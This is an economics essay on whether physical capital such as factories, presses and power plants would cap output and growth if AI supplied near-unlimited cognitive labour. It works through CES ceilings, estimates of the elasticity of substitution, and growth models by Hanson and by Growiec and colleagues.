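# Physical capital as a limit on economic growth when AI supplies abundant cognitive labour

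## What does it mean for physical capital to hold back growth?

A car plant needs presses, welding robots, paint lines and electricity, as well as people to design the cars, plan the shifts, order the parts and work out why a line has stopped. If the owner could hire any number of excellent engineers and managers for almost nothing, but could not get another press or megawatt of power, output would rise for a while. The new staff would schedule the presses better, catch faults before they turned into scrap, and redesign the body to need fewer stampings. Eventually the presses would be running day and night at top speed, and more engineers would add hardly any cars. From then on, making more cars would require building more presses.

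Artificial intelligence could put a whole economy in the position of that plant. The supply of AI thinking can multiply within a year or two, but factories, power stations and heavy machines take years to build. If production needs both, the slower-growing input limits how much the faster-growing one can add to output. A good part of the disagreement over whether AI will speed up economic growth a little or enormously is about how tight that limit is and how long it would last.

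### Machines, thinking and how they combine

Physical capital means the durable produced goods that firms use in production, such as factories, machinery, power plants, vehicles, robots and buildings. This excludes iron ore in the ground, which nobody produced, and the sheet steel that goes into a car, which the plant uses up at once. Cognitive labour is thinking, deciding and communicating that someone can do without being physically present.

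Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical and cognitive work. They count surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical because somebody has to be in the room, even though all three take a great deal of thought. As a rough guide to the size of the cognitive side, they note that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. That figure measures the share of workers, not the share of output that could be produced without machines. A planner who worked from home in 2020 was useful to a car maker because the company still had a plant with other people working in it.

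A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple one:

Y = F(K, S), with S = G(H, AI)

Y is output, K is physical capital, and S is total cognitive work, done partly by humans (H) and partly by AI. Every machine in K needs a human or artificial operator, so neither K nor S is much use alone. The formula does not specify how much additional S can make up for a shortage of K.

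Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, neither input can replace the other. A crane needs one operator, for example, and adding a second lifts nothing extra. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed raises output by less and less, up to a ceiling. At 1 or above, output has no ceiling, although it may rise slowly.

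Kording and Marinescu trace much of the disagreement between AI researchers and economists to this one number. In their framework, people who expect AI to cause explosive growth are treating physical production and intelligence as substitutes, while people who expect a mild effect are treating them as complements. Kording and Marinescu assume complements in their baseline and defend that choice mostly with everyday examples. Smarter controllers can raise the throughput of a car assembly line, but mechanical limits, safety and the balance of the line limit the gain. A meal takes a cook as well as a recipe, and they know of no recipe that dramatically increases the pleasure people get from food.

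The cases are persuasive about a particular kitchen or production line, but they are a weaker guide to what happens when people find a different way to get the same result, such as replacing a flight with a video call, which needs no aircraft. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technological progress may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make the two inputs easier to substitute. Whether the whole economy has a ceiling therefore depends on facts about production that we can't learn by studying one factory. Economists usually quantify this with the CES function, a production function in which the elasticity of substitution is the same at every mix of inputs.

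### How much cognitive work AI now supplies

By late 2026 the premise of nearly unlimited engineers was partly true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers mostly software work with checkable answers, gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, a model of August 2025. Since May 2026 the page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and an update in November 2026 found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Remote Labor Index covers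 a wider range of work, giving AI agents 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to animation. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% the following July, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

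The price has moved even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. Across the benchmarks, the cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*).

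The exact rate at which AI prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows with time, from a 75-fold annual rate when a score is new to 4.7-fold two years later, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so part of the fall comes from subsidy rather than technology. That is a fair objection to the estimated rate, but it hardly weakens the contrast with presses and power stations, since even 4.7-fold a year is far faster than the price of heavy machinery has ever fallen.

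### Why compute stands apart

Compute means the chips and data centres that run AI. Ordinary accounting treats it as physical capital because it is manufactured or built and wears out. Growiec and colleagues class it with robots and traditional equipment. They conclude that once AI can do every essential task, physical capital "such as compute and robots" will be the slowest-growing input that production cannot do without.

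Grouping data centres with other physical capital, though, hides a difference that matters for the car plant. A data centre can't stamp steel, but it supplies the plant with cognitive labour, and the price of a given amount of that labour is falling much faster than prices in the rest of the capital stock. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a given AI ability has fallen six times faster than the price of compute and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. If those multiples compare continuous rates of decline, compute got cheaper by roughly 35% a year and batteries by 13%. Battery prices are among the fastest-falling in manufacturing.

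So cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI's price. Most of the fall must come from better models and software, and from competition between sellers. An improved model can run on chips already in place, so the same data centre can do more cognitive work the next day, whereas an improved design for a factory press does little for presses already installed.

The quantity of compute is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, reports that the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, on a measure that includes memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic. No country's stock of factories and buildings has ever grown even 2.6-fold in a year. Compute can grow this fast partly because it is still a small share of all capital, so its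 builders can draw power, materials and construction crews away from other uses. An input that made up half of all capital could not grow this fast, because too little would be left to draw on.

Other physical capital is everything in the capital stock except compute, such as presses, power plants, trucks and buildings. It can stay almost unchanged for years even when compute rises steeply.

### A ceiling on output

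The claim that physical capital will hold back growth can mean quite different things. One meaning concerns the level of output, specifically how much more the economy could make with unlimited cognitive labour but only the machines that exist today. The car plant with free engineers is an example. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and cognitive labour is below 1, output can rise only to a finite multiple of its present level, which may be modest or large.

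This claim concerns how much an economy can produce and doesn't give a rate of growth. It would hold even if the engineers arrived overnight. The gain can still be large when there is a ceiling. An economy that hit a ceiling after doubling its output with the same machines would have gone through one of the largest changes in economic history.

### A limit on the growth rate

People keep building more machines, so a separate claim concerns how fast the capital stock can grow, which depends on three quantities. The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, and is about 3 in rich economies. The savings rate is the share of output that is invested rather than consumed. Depreciation is the share of the capital stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

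Suppose an economy has capital worth 300, produces 100 a year and invests 24 of that. The investment adds 8% to the capital stock, and if 5% of the stock wears out that year, the stock grows by 3%. Once plants make full use of the available cognitive labour, output cannot grow faster than capital for long. Another million AI engineers will not change the 3% growth rate of capital unless they change the share of output invested, the output per unit of capital, or the rate at which capital wears out.

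In Growiec and colleagues' framework, output, physical capital and total cognitive input all grow at the same rate in the long run, and capital determines that rate. They do not estimate it, and it is hard to predict, because an economy in which machines build machines might invest much more than 24% of its output or get its new factories running much sooner.

A gain in the level of output is easy to confuse with a gain in its growth rate because the two can look identical in the statistics for years. If AI doubles what an economy's existing machines can produce, and the improvement is spread evenly over 15 years, output grows by 4.7% a year and then stops growing. In a second economy, the capital stock grows by 4.7% a year, output grows with it, and both continue at that rate after the 15 years are over. A forecast of "4.7% growth from AI" could describe either economy. After 30 years, with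 nothing else changing, the first still produces twice what it did at the start, while the second produces four times as much, and after 45 years eight times.

The ceiling and the speed limit also affect each other. In the earlier example, the economy has capital of 300 and output of 100. If better management raises output to 150 with the same machines, the capital-output ratio drops from 3 to 2. The same savings rate of 24% now pays for investment of 36, which is 12% of the capital stock, so after depreciation the stock grows by 7% a year instead of 3%. The one-off 50% gain in output more than doubles the growth rate for as long as the new ratio lasts. So even if AI could raise output from today's machines by only 50%, growth could still rise well above its old pace.

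### Tasks that AI cannot do

The third claim is that production may stall because AI cannot do some necessary task at any price, so people have to do it and there are too few of them. If nobody knows how to make a robot that can fit a wiring harness into a car, a car plant needs human fitters, and without more of them a second row of presses would stand idle. If good harness-fitting robots exist but the world has built only a thousand, the plant is short of physical capital. The two cases look much the same from outside, but the first requires research, while the second requires time, steel and factories to build more robots.

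Growiec and colleagues treat this situation as a distinct transitional stage, in which some essential tasks still need human input while AI handles the rest. They add that replacing human physical work may take longer than replacing human cognitive work.

AI has not fully replaced human cognitive labour either. The best model on the Remote Labor Index still fails to deliver acceptable work on more than half of the projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models can still have long time horizons because, as METR explains, the test tasks are well specified and need little background, whereas most jobs involve other people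 and goals that no program can score.

This bottleneck is loosening quickly, at least for work at a screen. The figure for the same set of projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months. The world's stock of presses and power stations has not grown at anything like that rate. But a few tasks that AI still can't do can matter out of proportion to their number if production can't go ahead without them, and as long as they remain, machines may not be the scarce input. If a press is idle for half the day because no technician is available, the shortage is of technicians, and building another press would not fix it.

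## How much more could today's machines produce with unlimited thinking?

If AI supplied unlimited cognitive labour and nobody built another machine, how far output could rise would depend on two numbers in the CES function: how much the physical side of production matters today, and how easily thinking can substitute for machines. Economists know the first fairly well, but nobody has measured the second directly, so they use estimates of something similar.

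### From the formula to the ceiling

Let p be the amount of physical input and m the amount of cognitive input, both relative to today, so that each starts at 1. The CES function then gives output relative to today:

Y/Y₀ = [a·p^r + (1 − a)·m^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and a is the physical side's share of income today. In a competitive market, that share also measures how much output responds to a small increase in physical input. If a = 0.4, 1% more physical input raises output by about 0.4%.

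Holding the physical side fixed means that p stays at 1, so the first term in the bracket is just a. If σ is below 1, r is negative, and m^r shrinks as m grows. At σ = 0.5, for instance, r is −1 and m^r is 1/m, so ten times as much thinking cuts the second term to a tenth of its size. With unlimited thinking the second term vanishes and leaves a^(1/r), which is the same as

Ceiling on Y/Y₀ = (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

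When σ = 0.5, production is like a ten-hour job that includes four hours of physical work nobody can shorten. If the other six hours fall to zero, the same crew can finish 2.5 times as many jobs, which matches the formula's result of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts labour's share of US income at 60%, which leaves 40% for capital and suggests a = 0.4. That slightly overstates the share of machines and buildings, since some of it goes to owners of software and data centres. But a = 0.4 also assumes that AI can supply all human work, including bricklaying. If manual labour stays scarce, its wages should count towards a too. Manual occupations earned 30% of US wages in 2023, according to Kording and Marinescu, and 30% of labour's 60% is 18% of income. Adding that to capital's 40% raises a to about 0.6.

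The table below applies the formula to these two values to show how many times today's output the economy could produce with the same physical input.

| σ | a = 0.4, 10 times the thinking | a = 0.4, 1,000 times | a = 0.4, unlimited | a = 0.6, 10 times | a = 0.6, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
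| 1 | 4.0 | 63 | no ceiling | 2.5 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.9 and a = 0.4, it would be about 3,800 times today's output, too high to limit output in practice. Output after the first tenfold increase in thinking varies much less, from 1.5 times today's level at σ = 0.3 to 3.7 times at σ = 0.9 and 4.0 times at σ = 1. Whether σ is 0.7 or 1 therefore matters mostly after that first tenfold increase, which would require AI to supply nine times as much useful cognitive work as people do now.

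### A model in which intelligence saturates

Kording and Marinescu use the same formula with more detail inside each input. In their model, a physical sector combines machines with workers in physical jobs to produce P, and an intelligence sector combines AI capital with cognitive workers to produce I. Total output is

Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ does the job of r above and τ is the weight on the physical sector. Workers can move between the sectors. When AI takes over a cognitive task, some of the people who did it move to physical jobs, so P can rise even if nobody builds a machine.

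Their reason for expecting a ceiling comes from robotics and neuroscience, where an effector is any physical thing that changes the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but only until they run at their limits, like the presses in the car plant. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. They also assume that a 1% increase in the inputs to the intelligence sector raises its output by only 0.94%, a figure from professional services. This slows the approach to the ceiling but doesn't lower it, because intelligence (I) still grows without limit.

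As evidence, they point out that extra intelligence has brought modest gains so far. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. In studies they cite, Danish workers with chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and generative AI saved the whole US workforce about 1.4% of its time in late 2024. The number of researchers keeps rising, while each one contributes less to growth.

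Complementarity would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. The chatbots of 2024 added little to the total supply of thinking, so even an economy with σ well above 1 would have gained little from them. Researchers may be contributing less because earlier generations made the easy discoveries. Estimating σ would require increasing thinking while holding machines fixed, and none of these studies did that.

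Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no one has directly measured σ between their two sectors. They use 0.6, the middle of a range for capital and labour in US manufacturing. Their value for τ, the weight on the physical sector, does not come from data either. They chose 0.20 because it illustrates a path on which wages first rise and then fall.

In the paper's main simulation, both kinds of capital stay fixed while AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks. Output rises throughout. With the baseline values, the paper's equations give nearly six times as much output when AI does every intelligence task as when it does none. If AI capital then grows without limit, the multiple rises to about 18. That is far above the ceilings in the table because the physical sector earns only a quarter of income at the start of the simulation, and because all the former cognitive workers move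 into that sector and more than double its output.

These multiples are a poor guide to how much output could rise from today's level. Kording and Marinescu suggest that older computer technology had already automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. From that starting point, the same equations give 1.9 times the output at full automation and six times with unlimited AI. The baseline also implies that automating the first 14% tripled output, whereas one percentage point of extra growth a year over 35 years would have raised it by about 40%. If τ is 0.35, one of the alternatives they test, the 18-fold limit falls to about eightfold.

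So their conclusion that AI will bring a "significant but ultimately bounded transformation" rests on σ being below 1. The model gives little information about where the bound is, but more about how quickly output approaches it. Suppose AI capital starts at its baseline level and automation takes five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, output comes within 3% of its limit by the end of the five years. If it doubles every two years, output gets about 60% of the way to the limit in that time, so an economy could spend years well below it.

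### Where estimates of σ come from

The value of 0.6 comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), which uses the US manufacturing census, with more than 180,000 plants in each round. The method relies on the fact that wages differ from place to place, while a machine costs about the same everywhere. If σ were 1, a plant in a high-wage area would use enough extra machinery per worker to keep the split of its costs between capital and labour unchanged. Plants in high-wage areas spend a larger share of their costs on labour, so they add less machinery than that. From the size of that difference, Oberfield and Raval estimate that σ for a single plant is roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so a plant uses 3% to 5% more capital per worker where wages are 10% higher.

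High-wage areas might also have unusual technology or more skilled workers, which would distort the comparison. Oberfield and Raval therefore used only the wage differences that arise from the local climate or from the growth of industries outside manufacturing, and got values between 0.3 and 0.6.

Manufacturing as a whole is more flexible than a single plant. When wages rise, highly mechanised plants gain a cost advantage and customers move to them, so the sector becomes more mechanised even if no plant changes its methods. This shift between plants accounts for about a third of all substitution and brings σ for the sector to between 0.5 and 0.7.

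*σ* (Chirinko, 2008) surveys decades of other estimates, most of which measure how much capital firms use as its cost changes with prices, interest rates and taxes. The estimates range from zero to 3.4, with the highest coming from Mexican firms around major tax reforms. Chirinko judges that the evidence as a whole favours a value between 0.40 and 0.60 and is rather strongly against a value of 1. Investment in computers is an exception, with estimates of 1.59 for the United States and 1.33 for Britain.

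Firms take years to change their equipment, but much of the data records short-run movements. Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, found that methods that leave those movements in the data underestimate the elasticity by 40% to 70%. Oberfield and Raval's figures are less exposed to this problem because high-wage areas tend to stay high-wage for a long time. The correlation between local wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93.

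Some results favour a higher value. Balistreri, McDaniel and Wong (2002) estimated σ for 28 industries covering the whole US economy, and in 20 of them could not reject a value of 1. This is limited support for 1, since an imprecise estimate can also be compatible with 0.6. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, take the elasticity between capital and labour today to be no greater than 1. For rich economies, 0.4 to 0.7 seems a fair reading of this evidence, but only for substitution between capital and labour.

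### Do the estimates apply to abundant AI?

The question about AI is how well cognitive labour can substitute for machines, but labour in these studies includes welders as well as planners. When a plant in an expensive city buys a welding robot, the robot replaces manual labour. For abundant AI to relieve a shortage of machines, better planning would have to let the plant manage without the robot. Kording and Marinescu justify borrowing the estimate on the grounds that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input, which is truer of an architect's office than of a factory. It isn't obvious whether the right number is higher or lower than the borrowed one.

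Similar values elsewhere in the literature add little support. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, but for the elasticity between different tasks, and their figure traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates of this elasticity fall both above and below 1.

Epoch AI argued for a much higher elasticity of substitution (σ) in an analysis of AI automating all remote work, which it puts at 34% of job tasks. It used a CES function for remote and non-remote work, multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and assumed that half the people displaced would move to in-person jobs. At σ = 0.5, which it regards as a pessimistic lower bound, US output doubles. The ceiling formula alone would give 1.5 times current output, and the former remote workers now doing in-person jobs account for most of the rest. At σ = 10, which Epoch AI considers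 more likely, output grows more than tenfold.

Epoch AI draws part of its evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, most of them between 1 and 3.

Neither comparison provides much evidence about machines. In 2020 firms sent home the people whose work was easiest to do there, and government support propped up spending. The pandemic changed where people did their thinking but didn't multiply the amount of it. The skill studies compare two groups of workers who both use machines. Epoch AI's formula includes only remote and non-remote workers, not capital, so its tenfold increase in output assumes the necessary machines will be available.

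These estimates also all come from much smaller changes than the ones considered here. Wages differ between American cities by tens of percent, while the table above multiplies cognitive input by ten or a thousand. Oberfield and Raval define σ for manufacturing as the response to a small change in prices, given the plants that exist at the time, and they do not claim that one formula describes the sector at every mix of inputs. Their estimate of σ fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007, partly because customers had become less willing to switch between producers.

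A very large increase in thinking could push σ down further. Suppose AI can easily replace buildings and equipment in banking but can replace hardly any in bricklaying. At first, the extra thinking goes mainly to banking, and the economy as a whole looks flexible. After a thousandfold increase, banking costs next to nothing, most of the remaining cost is in work like bricklaying, and more thinking barely helps. An elasticity measured at the start would then overstate the ceiling, perhaps by a lot.

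The figures for ten times the thinking are more reliable than the ceilings because they extend the formula less far beyond what economists have observed. For σ between 0.5 and 0.7, they imply that today's machines could produce 1.6 to 3.0 times their present output, depending on whether manual labour stays scarce. That would be a very large gain, though far less than tenfold.

### More time and different purchases

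People who expect larger gains can reply that substitution gets easier over decades. A firm facing a shortage of machines today has to choose among existing methods, but a lasting shortage gives inventors a reason to find methods that need fewer machines. Oberfield and Raval modelled how this would change their own estimate of σ. In their model, if σ is below 1 in the short run, its long-run value lies between the short-run value and 1. A short-run σ of 0.6 could then become 0.8, which would raise the ceiling to 39 times today's output if a = 0.4 and nearly eight times if a = 0.6. With ten times the thinking, however, output would be only 3.4 or 2.2 times today's, respectively. Their model also keeps σ from rising above 1, so it doesn't support values like Epoch AI's.

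Households could also change what they buy. If films, tutoring, legal advice and software became much better and cheaper, people could be far better off with the same stock of factories. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, argues that spending "dematerialises" as incomes rise. On this view, rich people want things like better medical care, where the hard part may be research and design, rather than ten houses and ten aeroplanes each.

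This does raise σ for the economy above its value in any single factory, and the manufacturing estimates capture only part of the effect because they leave out most services. But the argument depends on people spending a larger share of their income on cognitive goods as those goods get cheaper, which has happened with some goods and not others. As Epoch AI points out, textiles became a larger part of the British economy when machines made them cheap during the Industrial Revolution. Agriculture, however, once made up most of output in many countries, and after enormous gains in productivity it accounts for only 1% to 2% of output in the United States. If the share of income spent on advice and entertainment also falls as they get cheaper, households will spend more of their income on housing, travel and other things that need physical capital, and the economy will get close to its ceiling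 sooner.

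## How fast could output grow once machines are the scarce input?

The ceilings above assume a fixed stock of machines. But part of each year's output goes into new plant and equipment, and a car maker short of press capacity can order more presses. If engineers, managers and manual workers are all abundant, a second identical plant makes as many cars as the first, and output rises in proportion to the number of plants. The economy's growth rate then depends on how quickly the number of plants grows.

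### When output is proportional to capital

Production has constant returns to scale if doubling every input doubles output. Doubling only the machines usually gives less than that, because the same workers have to spread themselves over more of them. When labour of every kind is abundant this drag disappears, and output is a fixed multiple of the capital stock:

Y = B·K

Economists call this an AK model, because they usually write the multiple as A. Here B is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. With a capital-output ratio of 3, B is one third today. Unlimited labour multiplies it by the ceiling from the CES function, which gives

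B = (1/3) × (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

If people save a share s of output and a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows at

growth = s·B − δ

and output grows at the same rate because it is proportional to capital. With a = 0.4 and σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2.5, so B is 0.83. Saving 20% of output then adds 16.7% to the capital stock each year, and after 5% depreciation the economy grows by about 12%. With today's B, the same saving and depreciation would expand the capital stock by only 1.7%.

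| σ | Yearly output per unit of capital (B) | Growth with 20% saved | Growth with 40% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 1.32 | 21% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 2.83 | 52% | 108% |

Scarce machines therefore limit how fast output can grow, but the limit can be high. At 12% a year, output doubles about every six years. Depending on σ and the savings rate, the formula gives growth rates from 5% to more than 100%, and the evidence on σ, which concerns capital and labour in general, is consistent with most rows of the table. The formula is also less reliable at the highest rates, because it assumes that a factory is productive as soon as somebody pays for it. An economy growing by 108% a year would have to more than double its factories every year.

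The saving rate would probably not stay at 20%. At σ = 0.5, a unit of capital would earn about 78% a year after wear, compared with about 8% today on the same assumptions, so a new machine would pay for itself in about 15 months. Trammell and Korinek point out that higher returns can raise or lower saving, because each dollar saved buys more future consumption, but savers also become richer and need to put less aside. More of total income would also go to owners of capital, who currently save more than wage earners, although in some models most capital belongs to retirees, who spend it quickly.

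Under the standard rule for patient savers, which Trammell and Korinek also use, consumption grows at (r − ρ)/η, where r is the return on capital, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. With r = 78%, ρ = 2% and η = 2, people would save about 52% of output and the economy would grow by 38% a year. With η = 4, they would save 29% and growth would be 19%. By this rough estimate, the 40% column is not unreasonably high.

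Two other adjustments reduce growth. The formula treats labour as free, but AI workers need data centres and robots need bodies, which compete with presses for investment. If a quarter of the 20% saved had to go on data centres and robots, growth at σ = 0.5 would drop from 12% to 7.5%. Machines that run day and night may also wear out sooner. Doubling depreciation to 10% would cut growth to about 7% at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0.3 the capital stock would stop growing.

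Robots also matter because, if manual labour stayed scarce, each new machine would have fewer workers to operate it, and growth from adding machines would fade. Trammell and Korinek describe an intermediate case in which machines can build machines unaided, but consumer goods still need people. Suppose a 1% increase in capital raises the output of consumer goods by 0.4%. If capital grows by 12% a year, households' consumption then grows by only a little under 5%.

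### Hanson's model

In the formula above, growth comes only from building more capital. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), added a falling price of computers and kept them apart from the rest of the capital stock. His production function is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories and roads to education. A is the general level of technology. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the inputs in this way makes the elasticity of substitution between them 1, so output has no ceiling.

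Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost more than the wages they would save, so nobody buys any. Computer prices fall while wages rise, until a machine costs no more than the wages it saves. Investors then buy machines until the wage for a job equals the cost of keeping a computer in it. From that point, the labour force can grow as fast as investors buy computers.

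To find the growth rate, Hanson assumes that the return investors demand stays constant. Other capital must then grow as fast as output, and the stock of computers must grow faster still, by the rate at which their price falls. Putting those two conditions into the production function gives

g = (g_A + α·g_H + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

where g_A is the growth of general technology, g_H is the growth of the human population, and d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. The formula then gives 4.3% a year, close to the world economy's growth in recent decades as he describes it.

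Once machines take over the work, labour's exponent moves to the computers. The value of γ rises to 0.27 and α falls to zero:

g = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The numerator is five times what it was, because falling computer prices now make all labour cheaper. The denominator is less than half its old size, because nearly every input can now grow along with output. The economy therefore doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If some jobs are kept for people, so that human labour retains an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rises only to 27 months. Raising all the exponents by a fifth, while assuming slower general technological progress so that past growth stays the same, brings the doubling time below six months.

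On the 45% path, factories and roads also grow by 45% a year. Hanson can allow this because he assumes that capital is produced and put to use instantly and never has to be replaced. Even under these assumptions, expanding the stock at that rate would take 135% of output if the capital-output ratio were 3. If investment in such capital took 40% of output, the ratio would have to be below 0.9. Hanson compares two steady paths without following an economy from one to the other, so he doesn't show how the ratio would fall.

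The following exercise is not in Hanson's paper. Suppose that builders can expand other capital by only 5% a year, and leave everything else as he has it. Other capital no longer keeps pace with output, so its contribution becomes a fixed 0.5 × 5% on the top of the fraction and β drops out of the bottom:

g = (1% + 2.5% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 18%

Slow construction thus cuts the growth rate by more than half, but the economy still doubles every four years. If other capital did not grow at all, the formula would give a growth rate of 14%.

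That resilience comes from the elasticity of 1. With output growing by 18% and other capital by 5%, output per unit of other capital would pass 2.5 times its starting level in a little over seven years. At σ = 0.5 and a = 0.4, it can't exceed that level, and growth would already have slowed towards 5%, the rate at which builders add capital. Growth of 18% is therefore more believable for a few years than as a permanent rate.

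### Software that copies itself onto hardware

Hanson uses the usual economic categories of capital and labour. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) replaces them with two categories based on physics. Making anything takes physical action and instructions for that action. Hardware is whatever performs the action, which includes manual labour and physical capital. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, which includes human thought and computer programs such as AI. People and machines can replace each other within hardware and, once AI can do every cognitive task, within software too. The elasticity of substitution between hardware and software is below 1.

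Programs cost almost nothing to copy, so the amount of AI at work can always expand to fill the available chips. The framework puts this as

digital software = knowledge × algorithmic skill × compute

Compute is part of the capital stock. If it keeps a constant share of that stock, doubling all physical capital also doubles the AI, and the fixed number of people matters less and less. Output becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model. Better algorithms raise output per unit of capital only up to a finite maximum, because hardware and software are complements. In *Industry 4.0?*, Growiec (2023) concludes that when AI does all production and research, the contribution of research to growth eventually falls to zero because cognitive labour is no longer scarce.

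The 2024 paper predicts that output would then grow as fast as compute, which it estimates at 20% to 30% a year from past trends. In the model's long run, compute is a constant share of capital, so power plants and presses would also have to grow at that rate. Chips grew that fast only while they were a small part of the capital stock. With 20% of output saved and 5% depreciation, the growth formula above implies that each unit of capital would have to produce 3.8 to 5.3 times as much as it does today. With 40% saved, it would have to produce 1.9 to 2.6 times as much. The prediction is possible, but it depends on σ and the saving rate, and the history of computing is not evidence about either.

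Growiec and colleagues also fitted the framework to US data for 1968 to 2019. They divided work into manual and cognitive parts using surveys of what each occupation involves, and divided capital in a similar way using the kinds of equipment each occupation uses. Software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. However, 1.5 points of the software growth was an assumed rate of technical progress, which the framework attributes entirely to software. In an alternative version that lets jobs become less manual over time, the assumed part falls to 0.7 points and the gap widens, with software growing by 3.9% a year and hardware by 0.7%. So the finding that thinking has grown faster than physical action holds up fairly well.

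The same data give little support to the idea that a shortage of hardware would soon limit growth. They chose an elasticity of 0.83 because it best fitted average growth, the share of wages in income and the pay gap between cognitive and manual work. At that value and with their other settings, unlimited software would raise output per unit of hardware to about 60 times its average over the period, a ceiling so high that it would hardly matter for a generation. However, they did not estimate the elasticity directly, and they note that 0.83 is above the usual 0.6 for capital and labour.

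In this simplified framework, raw materials and energy are free and unlimited, and all machines form a single pool of capital, whatever their age or purpose. A lorry that carries twice the load counts as more capital, not better technology, so part of what an engineer would call improvement appears as growth in the amount of capital.

The September 2026 paper on redistribution by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka rests on the same framework, which is the source of its claim about the slowest-growing essential input. If thinking can spread to whatever hardware exists, it cannot stay scarcer than hardware for long. Growiec and colleagues add that AI's share of output could rise sharply for a time before a shortage of machines holds it back, by an amount that depends on how much existing equipment, designed for human operators, AI can run. They expect households to save enough to keep output growing,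 but do not model the saving decision.

This argument leaves open whether chips, robots or ordinary equipment would run short. If a factory needs all three in roughly fixed proportions, its output can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of them, which is more likely to be ordinary equipment, such as presses, than chips.

### Compute or hard tasks as the limit

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar formula with compute as the only scarce input. He defines artificial general intelligence as the knowledge of how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and assumes that compute grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can't keep rising unless the economy does more of that work or the work's value rises without limit. The rest, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present scale without limiting output growth.

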